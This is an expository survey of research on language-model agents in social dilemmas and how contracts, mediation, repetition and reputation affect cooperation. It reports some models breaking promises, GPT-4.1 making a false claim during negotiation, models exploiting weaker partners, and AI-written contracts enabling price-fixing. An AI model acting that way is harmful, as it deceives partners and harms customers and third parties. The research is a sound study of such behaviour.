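Delegating is never worse than the other two actions and is sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant. Mediation requires no payments, but the players must be able to give the mediator control of their actions. In the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, no mediator of this kind can make delegating dominant. Under the rule above, for example, an investor whose trustee shares without delegating gets 6 by delegating but 10 by handing over the money directly.

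In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in the four games, as contracts can. The experiment tested which of them language models can use in practice.

### Models, prompts and votes

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model. Each model was instructed to maximize its own total points. The prompts didn't name the games and labeled the actions A0, A1 and so on. Each model gave a probability for each action, and software drew the action from those probabilities.

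As described earlier, each contract assigned one number to each action, and everyone voted on the players' proposals. Players could approve as many proposals as they liked, and a random draw settled ties. The winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

Mediators went through the same proposals and vote but needed no separate acceptance, since a player could simply decline to delegate.

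Except in the reputation tests, where partners kept changing, every model played three times with each combination of the other models and copies of itself, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. To combine results across games, the researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what a player gets when everyone defects and 1 is what a player gets when everyone cooperates. In the Trust Game, for instance, 0 stands for $4 and 1 for $10.

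### Contracts came first on average

Without a mechanism, the average score was only 0.07 because the newer models almost always defected, including the two that ran without built-in reasoning. Earlier studies had linked defection to reasoning, but these results suggest that defection is now common in models with or without reasoning. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in Public Goods, where it kept its unit about 80 percent of the time.

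Rescaling the average payoffs for each game gives:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
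| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation came from Public Goods. The two did equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mediation and repetition both did slightly better than contracts in the Trust Game. With only four games, this is weak evidence that contracts beat mediation in general. The evidence that contracts and mediation both beat reputation is much stronger, because they did so in every game.

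GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which plausibly explains the gap in Public Goods. If one of three players doesn't delegate, the mediator has no good option for the other two, who get only 1 each even if both contribute. Under a sound contract, a player who keeps the unit has to pay the others, so contributing remains worthwhile for them. Larger groups are also more likely to include at least one of these two models. Among all possible line-ups of the six models, 44 percent of pairs contain neither, but only 30 percent of trios do.

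Repetition worked poorly in the three-player Public Goods game, where a player can punish one free-rider only by withholding a contribution that would also have helped the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of both Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, which gave their partners little reason to start cooperating.

### Why reputation did so poorly

The models responded to partners' records in ways that are hard to reconcile with the incentives. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. When a partner had defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time.

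In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the record was shorter and when another round was less likely. Theory predicts the opposite of the second result, because players who expect fewer future rounds have less to lose from a bad reputation.

Longer records may simply confuse some models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see. When playing a public goods game without reasoning, Llama-4-Scout contributed every time with no history, 0.2 percent of the time after seeing one round, 99.3 percent after three, and never after five. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time, however many rounds it saw.

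Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and how to respond. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a reputation record has to be interpreted, and the models had no way to agree on what counted as good behavior. This fits the models' written reasoning, which mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 percent of reputation decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. A reputation system that labeled players as trustworthy or not might therefore do much better than the two tested.

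### When better-scoring models spread

Users are likely to switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. All models start with equal shares of the population. At each step, the simulation works out what each model earns on average against the current mix, and then updates the shares:

new share ∝ old share × exp(0.1 × payoff).

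If one model always earned 1 more than another, its share relative to the other's would grow by about 10.5 percent per step, and 2.7-fold in ten steps. As the shares change, so do the payoffs, because each model meets a different mix of opponents. After 1,000 steps, the average scores were:

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
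| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates. With any of the three mechanisms simulated, it removes models that fail to cooperate. The researchers couldn't simulate selection with reputation, because a player's payoff then depends on a series of partners rather than on one match-up.

The rise to about 1 means that the six models included some that cooperate well under each mechanism, and that these earned the most. No model learns in this simulation, so the rise isn't evidence that models improve with practice. Among the models that cooperate well, contracts no longer have an advantage over repetition, which doesn't need anyone to enforce a payment. Contracts have an advantage in mixed populations, where some players reason badly.

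Selection can also reverse a ranking. In one run of Public Goods with contracts, Qwen began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest, after the models it had profited from became rarer. A high score in a mixed group is therefore a poor predictor of how a model would do against stronger opponents.

### One sound proposal is often enough

The models wrote good contracts more often than one might infer from the average scores. In Public Goods, 94 percent of their proposals made contributing at least weakly dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent made cooperating at least weakly dominant, and the rest came from Qwen and made cooperation only an equilibrium.

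The other two games were harder. A contract for the Traveler's Dilemma has to set four numbers instead of two. To make a price of 5 weakly dominant, the number for 5 must exceed the number for 4 by at least 2 and the numbers for 3 and 2 by at least 3. To make it an equilibrium, the number for 5 only has to be 1 higher than each of the others. Claude's contracts usually achieved only the equilibrium. In the Trust Game, Claude's contracts supported cooperation 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the other models. One likely reason is that the trustee gains 10 by keeping the money, so a payment that would be generous in the Prisoner's Dilemma is too small to change the trustee's choice.

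Only one player needed to write a good contract, because the players chose among the proposals by vote. If each of two players had an independent 60 percent chance of writing a sound contract, at least one contract would be sound 84 percent of the time. The players would still have to recognize it, and they usually seem to have done so. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and players then accepted the winning contract at even higher rates. The Trust Game was the exception for contracts.

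### Winners and losers under the same contract

Full cooperation scores 1, but Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it. It could exceed 1 by collecting payments from players who defected under a contract, which lowered those players' scores. After selection, few such players remained, and both versions fell to about 1.

In Public Goods with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had kept their units. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts and note that the problem usually disappears once GPT-4o and Qwen become rarer.

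The figures suggest that a few very large payments also affected the results. Claude's average comes from three repeats and has an error margin of 0.62, which is consistent with two normal repeats averaging about 1.47 and one averaging about −0.4. The lowest payoff in the base game is 0.5, so a negative average could only come from payments to other players. Qwen and both versions of Gemini have unusually high averages with wide margins in the same game, as they would if they had received the money.

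The prompt set no limit on payments. One example contract included with it pays a player 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other. If only one of three players chose the second action, that player would owe 9 points toward each of the other two players' rewards plus the 3-point charge, for a total of 21. This is fourteen times what a player gets from full cooperation, so one such mistake could wipe out the gains from many good games. A cap on payments would have prevented this while still allowing payments easily large enough to deter defection.

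### A game that needed no payments

As a check, the researchers also used the Stag Hunt, which resembles the hunting and foraging game in the previous section. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, so each player only has to expect the other to join in. The results were almost the reverse of those in the four dilemmas:

| Mechanism | Average payoff (hunting together pays 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
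| Contracts | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Extended reputation | 4.89 |
| Basic reputation | 4.96 |

Contracts did little or nothing for the two weaker models. GPT-4o's average rose from 3.25 to 3.53, and Qwen's stayed at about 3.5. Every other mechanism brought both models to at least 4.3. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. In this game, a contract adds payments that a model must work out but doesn't remove any temptation to defect, whereas a model can see directly from its partner's record that the partner hunts stags.

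### How far to trust the ranking

The experiment gave contracts ideal conditions. Enforcement was perfect, as it was with the reinforcement-learning agents. All players knew the exact payoffs, and a contract needed at most four numbers. Mediation had a similar advantage because the mediator always followed its rule. Repetition doesn't depend on outside enforcement, so its 0.59 is more impressive than it looks next to 0.80.

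The vote may also explain part of the difference. Before playing under a contract or a mediator, the models saw one another's plans and chose one by vote, but they had no such stage under repetition and reputation. Tewolde acknowledges that the voting procedure may have driven the success of contracts and mediation, and describes the results as a comparison of particular implementations. Letting models vote on a nonbinding plan before a repeated game would help separate the effect of voting from that of payments.

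Another concern, raised in the LessWrong forum post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, is that classic games probably appear in the training data and that small changes in wording can alter what models do. Neutral labels didn't always hide the game. In a transcript that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini recognizes the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs. The post also argues that language models aren't very strategic, which looks dated. The newer models in these experiments mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what other self-interested players would do, and this reasoning led them to defect without a mechanism and cooperate with one.

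### Newer models still defect

The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) ran the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a later group of models that included GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Again, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

They then told the models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If two players tend to choose alike, a player who cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Six of the nine models acted as if it is, moving from constant defection at 0 percent similarity to constant cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

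When the scores were based on the models' actual answers to test questions, this recovered 2 to 80 percent of the possible gain, depending on the questions and who judged the similarity. Kundu and colleagues rank the best version alongside contracts, but they tested it only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared the results with averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, contracts recovered 84 percent and mediation 83 percent. Some models also cooperated when the similarity score came from random die rolls, so anyone who could fake a score could exploit them.

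Recent models seem to use reputation more sensibly than the earlier results imply. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in repeated games. A partner's reputation influenced the models' early choices, and the partner's actual strategy mattered most as the game went on. In a game where cooperating was the best choice, all three cooperated every time. However, none of these studies repeats the contract experiment with newer models.

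### Paid commitments in bank runs

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two recent GPT models, in a simulated bank run. In each run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank can repay everyone if they wait, but early withdrawals force it to sell assets at a loss. Without a mechanism, the bank failed in 77 percent of runs.

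The researchers compared three kinds of binding commitment. The bank could pay depositors who promised to stay, it could ask them to stay without payment, or the depositors could form a coalition among themselves. They also tested lenders deciding whether to renew a company's debt, and backers deciding whether to fund a project. On a scale from the worst possible welfare (0) to the best (1), the averages were:

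| | Bank run | Debt renewal | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Paid commitments | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Unpaid agreements | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Coalitions | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Paid commitments helped in all three settings but were never the best option. The payments added to the debts of an already fragile bank, so it made few offers. Transfers between players in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't have this drawback.

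The bank run also resembles the Stag Hunt more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone else stays, a depositor does best by staying too, and so needs reassurance rather than a reward. An unpaid commitment provides that reassurance by showing that others can't withdraw their money. So these results aren't evidence against payments in games where defecting is dominant, but they suggest checking which kind of problem the agents face before paying them to cooperate.

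The averages also don't show the large differences between models. One of the GPT models lost all five of its bank runs without a mechanism, all five with paid commitments, and four of five with each of the alternatives.

### A market where contracts got in the way

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a case where contracts seem to have done harm. Eighteen agents, all running the older model DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good and benefited only from the other two. When two agents agreed on a trade, either could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. The agents could always talk, and they remembered how their partners had behaved.

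Honest agents earned an average total of 1,209 with no added mechanism, 1,130 with contracts and 1,556 with a mediator that carried out trades for both sides. Traders that always cheated joined gradually, but contracts were already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of these traders had joined.

A contract here covered a single trade, and both sides had to negotiate and sign it first. Trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts, let another 725 expire, and breached 21 percent of those that came due. The penalty for a breach was 6 points regardless of the size of the trade, so an agent could gain more than it lost by breaking a large contract. For example, an agent that held back three units and exchanged them elsewhere for goods worth 3 points each would gain 9 points.

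The result comes from one run per mechanism, so a 7 percent shortfall could easily be chance. The drop in trade is harder to attribute to chance. Repeated dealing and memory already supported a lot of honest trade in this market, so contracts could add less than in a one-shot dilemma, and each trade under a contract required extra steps. Ng and Shen found that agents used the mediator for 58 percent of trades when it was available, probably because it took only one step and cost nothing.

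## Language models that write their own contracts

In the four small games, writing a contract meant choosing two to four numbers. Tewolde and colleagues found that most proposals for the two simplest games supported cooperation. Ordinary agreements have to state who does what, when, and what happens if something goes wrong. Agents that draft such terms can make mistakes, leave things out, or later disagree about what they agreed to.

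### Early attempts

Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, let agents negotiate in ordinary language in Minecraft, a video game about digging up and gathering materials. In one printed negotiation, the agents Gizmo and Glitch share a mound with 12 pieces of iron and 6 diamonds. Each piece of iron is worth 4 emeralds to Gizmo, and each diamond is worth 5 to Glitch. They agreed at once that Gizmo should mine the iron and Glitch the diamonds, then haggled over a payment:

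| Proposal | Gizmo pays | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's opening offer | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's reply | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second offer | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second reply, which Gizmo accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch turned down the opening offer because it forgot to subtract the 10 emeralds from Gizmo's total, and it described its demand for 14 as an equal split. It then asked for 11, arguing that diamonds take more effort to mine. Gizmo paid more than it had first offered. Neither agent considered what it would get without a deal, although in theory that sets the limits of what each should accept.

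Even so, the contracts gave each material to the agent that valued it most, which did not happen when the agents played selfishly without a contract. In a version of the river-cleaning game, a contract with fixed roles did better than one that made the agents switch tasks, and both did better than no contract. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave the agents less freedom by fixing the wording of each contract and letting them choose only the amount. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two shops each set a low or high price for coconuts. Both earn $20 if both prices are low and $10 if both are high. If the prices differ, the shop with the high price earns $30 and the other earns nothing. GPT-4 proposed that a shop with a high price pay the other $15, which works because any amount above $10 makes the low price dominant.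 But it misread the game without a contract, planning to set a low price if the other shop refused, when a high price would have earned more whatever the other shop did.

In a four-player version of Harvest, contracts raised the total harvest by a third, from 10.3 to 13.7 apples, and made the apples last 18 rounds instead of 13. These are averages of only five games per condition. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. GPT-4 sometimes agreed to limits on picking, picked the apples anyway and paid the penalty. Claude 2 turned down more contracts and often earned more when it played against GPT models.

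### A board game that requires trade

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite corner. Entering a square uses up a chip of its color. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who supplies the chips for all six keeps 10 chips and scores 70.

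The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They promise to pay for a certain number of each other's later moves, and can break the promise when the time comes. Before play, they may also negotiate a contract for up to eight turns. Wyse and colleagues tested three forms:

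| Contract | What the players agree | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tile contract | Who pays for which squares | A program transfers the chip when the player moves there |
| Plain-language contract | Who pays for which squares | A judge reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the deal covers it |
| Points contract | How many of the 20 finishing points a player gives the other | A program transfers the points at the end |

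The judge is always the language model Qwen-3-235B. For the tile and points contracts, it only turns the conversation into a structured list, which both players must accept. Under a tile contract, a player who can't supply a promised chip immediately scores zero.

The players were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models, all released in 2025. In the main experiments, each played against a copy of itself. The models were prompted to care only about their own score. The prompts also included the best routes for both players, so that the test would measure bargaining more than route-finding.

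### One contract from offer to payment

In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, neither player could finish alone. Red opened by offering red chips for two squares, one of which was blue. Blue corrected this and falsely claimed that it could finish without help by a longer route. Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer.

Red's new draft assigned a red chip to the green goal square and left out a red square that Blue had to cross. A program would have enforced this draft as written, so Blue would have had to rely on an unenforced promise to cross the omitted square. Blue spotted the error and rewrote the terms, and both agreed. In the final contract, Blue supplies the chips for three blue squares on Red's route, and Red supplies the chips for two red squares and the goal square on Blue's route.

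The judge then has to turn this into six entries. One of them, for example, names a square and states that Red gives Blue a red chip there. The paper prints only the negotiation, but the rules settle the rest if both players accept the list and follow the routes they described. Those routes differ, but the colors come in the same order:

| Move | Color of the square | Who pays for Red's move | Who pays for Blue's move |
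|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | Blue, under the contract | Blue |
| 2 | Red | Red | Red, under the contract |
| 3 | Blue | Blue, under the contract | Blue |
| 4 | Red | Red | Red, under the contract |
| 5 | Blue | Blue, under the contract | Blue |
| 6 | Green | Red | Red, under the contract |

Each player uses six chips, keeps ten and scores 70, which gives the best possible joint result. Without the extra green chip, Red would have scored 75 and Blue 65, so Blue's false claim happened to produce an equal split.

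A points contract on another board was much less equal. Blue needed one red chip from Red, who could finish without help. Red demanded 20 points if Blue finished, Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then asked for 15 but said in the same message that it would accept 18 if Red refused, so Red held out for 18. If both players finish in six moves, Red ends with 83 points and Blue with 57.

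This contract does give Red a reason to keep its promise of a chip, since Red gives up 5 points by handing over the chip and gains 18 if Blue finishes. But the coded version leaves out a condition. The players had agreed that Blue would give Red the points if it finished with Red's help, while the structured list records only who owes how many points when a player finishes. This doesn't matter on this board because Blue can't finish alone. On a board where it could, Red would receive 18 points without helping.

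### What the contracts changed

These are the averages across all six models and all boards, except where the table notes otherwise:

| | No contract | Points | Plain language | Tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 78% | 75% | 89% |
| Inequality (0 = equal scores, 0.5 = one player gets everything) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Games in which both finished | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
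| Games with an agreed contract | – | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| Promises broken outside the contract | 32% | 30% | 33% | 29% |
| Both beat what they could score alone (boards where only Blue needs help) | 0% | 10% | 9% | 6% |

Only the tile contract clearly raised the joint score, and the gains came mostly from three models. Qwen-3-30B rose from 52 to 82 percent of the maximum, Qwen-3-235B from 66 to 90 and GPT-4.1 from 72 to 88. The two Llama models didn't improve, and one already scored 97 percent without a contract.

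In a second version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so they had fewer promises to break. In this version, the tile contract raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 percent, which suggests that its main benefit was replacing promises that players might break.

On the boards where only Blue needed help, the tile contract raised Blue's average score by 68 percent and did not significantly change Red's. About half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares, even though Red had the stronger position. Red therefore had little to gain from signing. A points contract can give Red points for its help, but in 39 percent of games on these boards, only one player received any points from the contract.

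The plain-language contract did worst in games where both players needed help. Both finished in 46 percent of those games, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a tile contract. The terms don't explain the difference, because both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game when the players needed four. The players still had to arrange more help during play, but they made fewer than half as many offers to do so with a plain-language contract as with a tile contract. Models that declined to trade cited the contract as a reason 94 percent of the time when it was in plain language, compared with 74 percent when it was a tile contract. They seem to have treated the plain-language contract as covering more than it did.

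That may be due more to a missing step than to ordinary language. Players with a tile contract saw a short list of the agreed squares and had to confirm it, whereas players with a plain-language contract had only their conversation to rely on. A written summary in ordinary language might have prevented much of the problem, but the experiment didn't include one.

The judge was reliable when it approved a move under the contract. Wyse and colleagues found 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, and in all three the judge confused a square with a nearby one. This check doesn't measure how often the judge refused a move that the contract covered.

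### Stronger and weaker partners

Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with the much weaker Qwen-3-30B on boards where both players needed help. Their average scores were:

| | GPT-4.1 as Red | Qwen as Blue | GPT-4.1 as Blue | Qwen as Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 51.5 |
| Points contract | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 34.6 |
| Plain-language contract | 22.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
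| Tile contract | 54.0 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

Without a contract, Qwen, the weaker model, came out ahead. When Qwen played Red, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen would use GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stop helping. This probably wasn't clever exploitation, because Qwen broke promises to copies of itself just as often and averaged only 5.8 points in those games.

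The tile contract solved most of the problem by removing both players' choice about whether to keep a promise. Even the plain-language contract helped here, but it lowered the average score from 70 to 39 between two copies of Haiku 4.5, which kept almost all their promises anyway. The value of a contract therefore depends heavily on how the partner would behave without one.

Models did take advantage of partners in a weaker position. When GPT-4.1 played Red on boards where only Blue needed help, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if it could see Blue's chips and route, and 5.1 if it couldn't. An agent that needs help may therefore do better by keeping its situation private.

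### What the contract leaves out

Nothing unexpected can happen in CT-Bench, since the colors of the squares never change. Most real agreements run into something the parties didn't plan for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why economists and lawyers regard contracts as routinely incomplete. People can't foresee every situation, writing terms for all of them costs too much, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. The parties may also leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

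Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom add an implied term that workers shouldn't break things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. The two researchers wanted to show that designers can't write a complete reward for an AI system, just as people can't write a complete contract. The point also applies to contracts between AI agents, because a program that carries out only the listed terms has no implied ones.

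Contracts written in ordinary language can cover unexpected events, but agents still have to think of including them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models agreed on good contracts when uncertainty was low, but in one highly uncertain setting only 3 of 9 pairings produced a contract that benefited both sides. A simple program that started with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached did better. The models rarely added clauses for things going wrong unless the prompt told them to.

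Nobody enforced these contracts, and the models broke them in 16 to 90 percent of runs against a cooperative partner, even when the terms were easy to meet. Telling the models not to break them, or giving them an incentive to comply, cut breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent but also significantly reduced the models' earnings.

Enforcing a contract can shift the problem to behavior the contract doesn't cover. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. The contract can depend on cooperation but not on effort. Models discussed the terms in ordinary language, and another model turned them into a program that enforced them. Models told to maximize their own payoff cooperated 82 percent of the time but scored only about 40 percent for efficiency, because many cooperated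 with low effort. Their efficiency under these contracts was 60 percentage points lower than that of models told to maximize the group's total, compared with 16 points lower when there was no hidden effort.

Newer models didn't exploit this gap more than older ones. Under the enforced contracts, selfish copies of GPT-4o scored about 1 percent on efficiency, while the four newer models, including GPT-5.4, scored 38 to 61 percent. Some of that difference may come from how well the models wrote the contracts.

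A contract written as code can also keep a bad rule in place. In a fishing game with a predictable fish population, the models could have written the ideal catch limit into their contract, but they set limits far below what the fish could sustain. Efficiency fell from 84 percent without a contract to 65 percent with an enforced one. The models renegotiated in only 12 percent of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient.

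### Code or a judge

A program applies its terms the same way every time, and both sides can check in advance what it will do. It follows those terms even if the parties forgot a square or a limit no longer makes sense. A judge can consider what the parties meant, but the parties then depend on an interpretation they can't fully predict when they sign.

When a language model judges a contract with missing terms, it may supply a standard term that the parties would have rejected. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) gave models only a contract's title and asked how the contract would settle a question. The models' answers seemed to reflect what such contracts usually say, and their accuracy fell to barely above chance for an artist's contract with unusual terms. A judge with the full text can do better, but it may make the same mistake where the text is silent.

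The experiments so far don't measure this trade-off fairly. CT-Bench favors coded contracts because nothing unexpected happens in it, and Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that these contracts may do worse in less predictable settings. Huang and colleagues found that plain-language contracts raised selfish models' efficiency in the hidden-effort game from 0 to only 10 percent, while coded contracts raised it to 39 percent. But they told the models that nobody would enforce the plain-language contracts, so the difference reflects enforcement as well as wording.

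Combining text and code seems more promising than using either alone. Huang and colleagues took the Ricardian contract as a model. In this kind of contract, the ordinary text is the binding agreement, a program carries it out as closely as possible, and a court settles disputes by the text. Routine payments then need no judge, and a mistake in the code doesn't change what the parties owe. Someone still has to check that the program matches the text, and Huang and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure how well it does.

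### Renegotiation as a loophole

People often accept a vague or flexible contract because they expect the other side to be reasonable. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that expectation holds between two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The contract gives the buyer an option to buy it for $15,000.

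If the buyer must either pay $15,000 or go without, it will buy only an adapted product. The seller therefore spends $8,000 adapting it and earns $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and offer a new price, it can wait until the seller has spent the $8,000 and then offer almost nothing. The seller would accept because it has no better use for the product. A seller who expects this won't adapt it.

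In an earlier experiment with people, sellers adapted the product in 67 percent of pairs under the flexible contract, compared with 42 percent without a contract. The models adapted it in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 288 with the flexible one. When Yao and colleagues asked buyers directly what they would offer for an adapted product, none named a price above $1,000. The sellers made the same choices when the prompt didn't tell the models to maximize profit.

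These sellers saw the loophole and refused to invest, so no one gained the $4,000 of value that adapting the product would have created. The researchers wrote the contracts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have ruled out a new offer if they had written the terms themselves.

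## Contracts as a safety measure for AI agents

AI agents that each serve their own user perfectly can still do damage together. Agents running the fishing boats described at the start, for example, could destroy the stock without any of them malfunctioning. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, conclude that aligning each agent with its user isn't enough when the users' interests differ. They define conflict as any outcome in which agents with different goals miss a change that would benefit some of them and harm none, which includes both overfishing and war.

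One of their examples is GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 language models had to share a fishing lake or a pasture, or limit industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but recent ones also defect in one-shot dilemmas when nothing changes their incentives.

Contracts are attractive for AI agents because they don't depend on anyone's goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues call this approach morality-agnostic. A marketplace or cloud provider can offer enforceable contracts to every agent that does business there, whoever built it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives this role to a central authority, which supplies the legal framework and enforces the contracts that the agents write.

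In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe systems that would have to be built around AI agents. They compare these systems to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, and changing an agent's own behavior to training a driver. Two of the systems matter most for contracts. Commitment devices, such as escrow accounts and smart contracts, hold agents to their agreements. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company whose identity has been verified, so that someone is responsible for the agent's debts. That identity can stay private until, for example, a court needs it.

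Such devices could also help agents pay for shared projects. In an assurance contract, which is how Kickstarter works, people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. The earlier project costs 1.5 and is worth 1 to each of three people. If each pledges 0.5 and the project needs all three pledges, anyone who withholds theirs loses the 0.5 they would have gained. Chan and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious use, in which agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their rivals did the same. That contract would work only if each company could check what the others were training.

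A device for keeping agreements also works for bad agreements, which is why Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use."

### Contracts that fix prices

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers "cooperate" by both asking 5 instead of 2. Their customers would call this price-fixing.

Jackson and Wilkie work through a more realistic case, Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and all customers buy from the cheapest. Firms that charge the same price split the market. Suppose two firms can each make a unit for 2, and customers buy 10 − p units in total at price p. A monopolist would charge 6. The customers' gain below is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

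| | Both firms charge 2 | Both firms charge 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 8 | 4 |
| Profit of each firm | 0 | 8 |
| Customers' gain | 32 | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

Without a contract, if one firm charges 6, its rival can charge 5.9, take the whole market and earn 15.99. The firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 2. Suppose instead that each firm promises to pay the other 8 if it undercuts a price of 6. Each firm earns 8 when both charge 6, and slightly less if it undercuts and pays, so both charge 6. Neither can gain by changing its promise, because a firm that wanted more than half of the profit would have to pay its rival about as much to stop it from undercutting. Together the firms gain 16, while their customers lose 24.

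The result changes if the firms choose quantities, which economists call Cournot competition. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 30 minus the total output. Without promises, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. Together they would earn the most, 225, by making 15 units in total. But one firm can commit to making 18 units and pay the other 36 to make none, which is the most the other could earn by competing against those 18 units. The first firm sells at 12 each and keeps 180 after the payment. The firms can't both earn 180 when there is only 225 to share, so no pair of unilateral promises supports the monopoly output. Jackson and Wilkie note that this failure to cooperate is good for society, because customers benefit.

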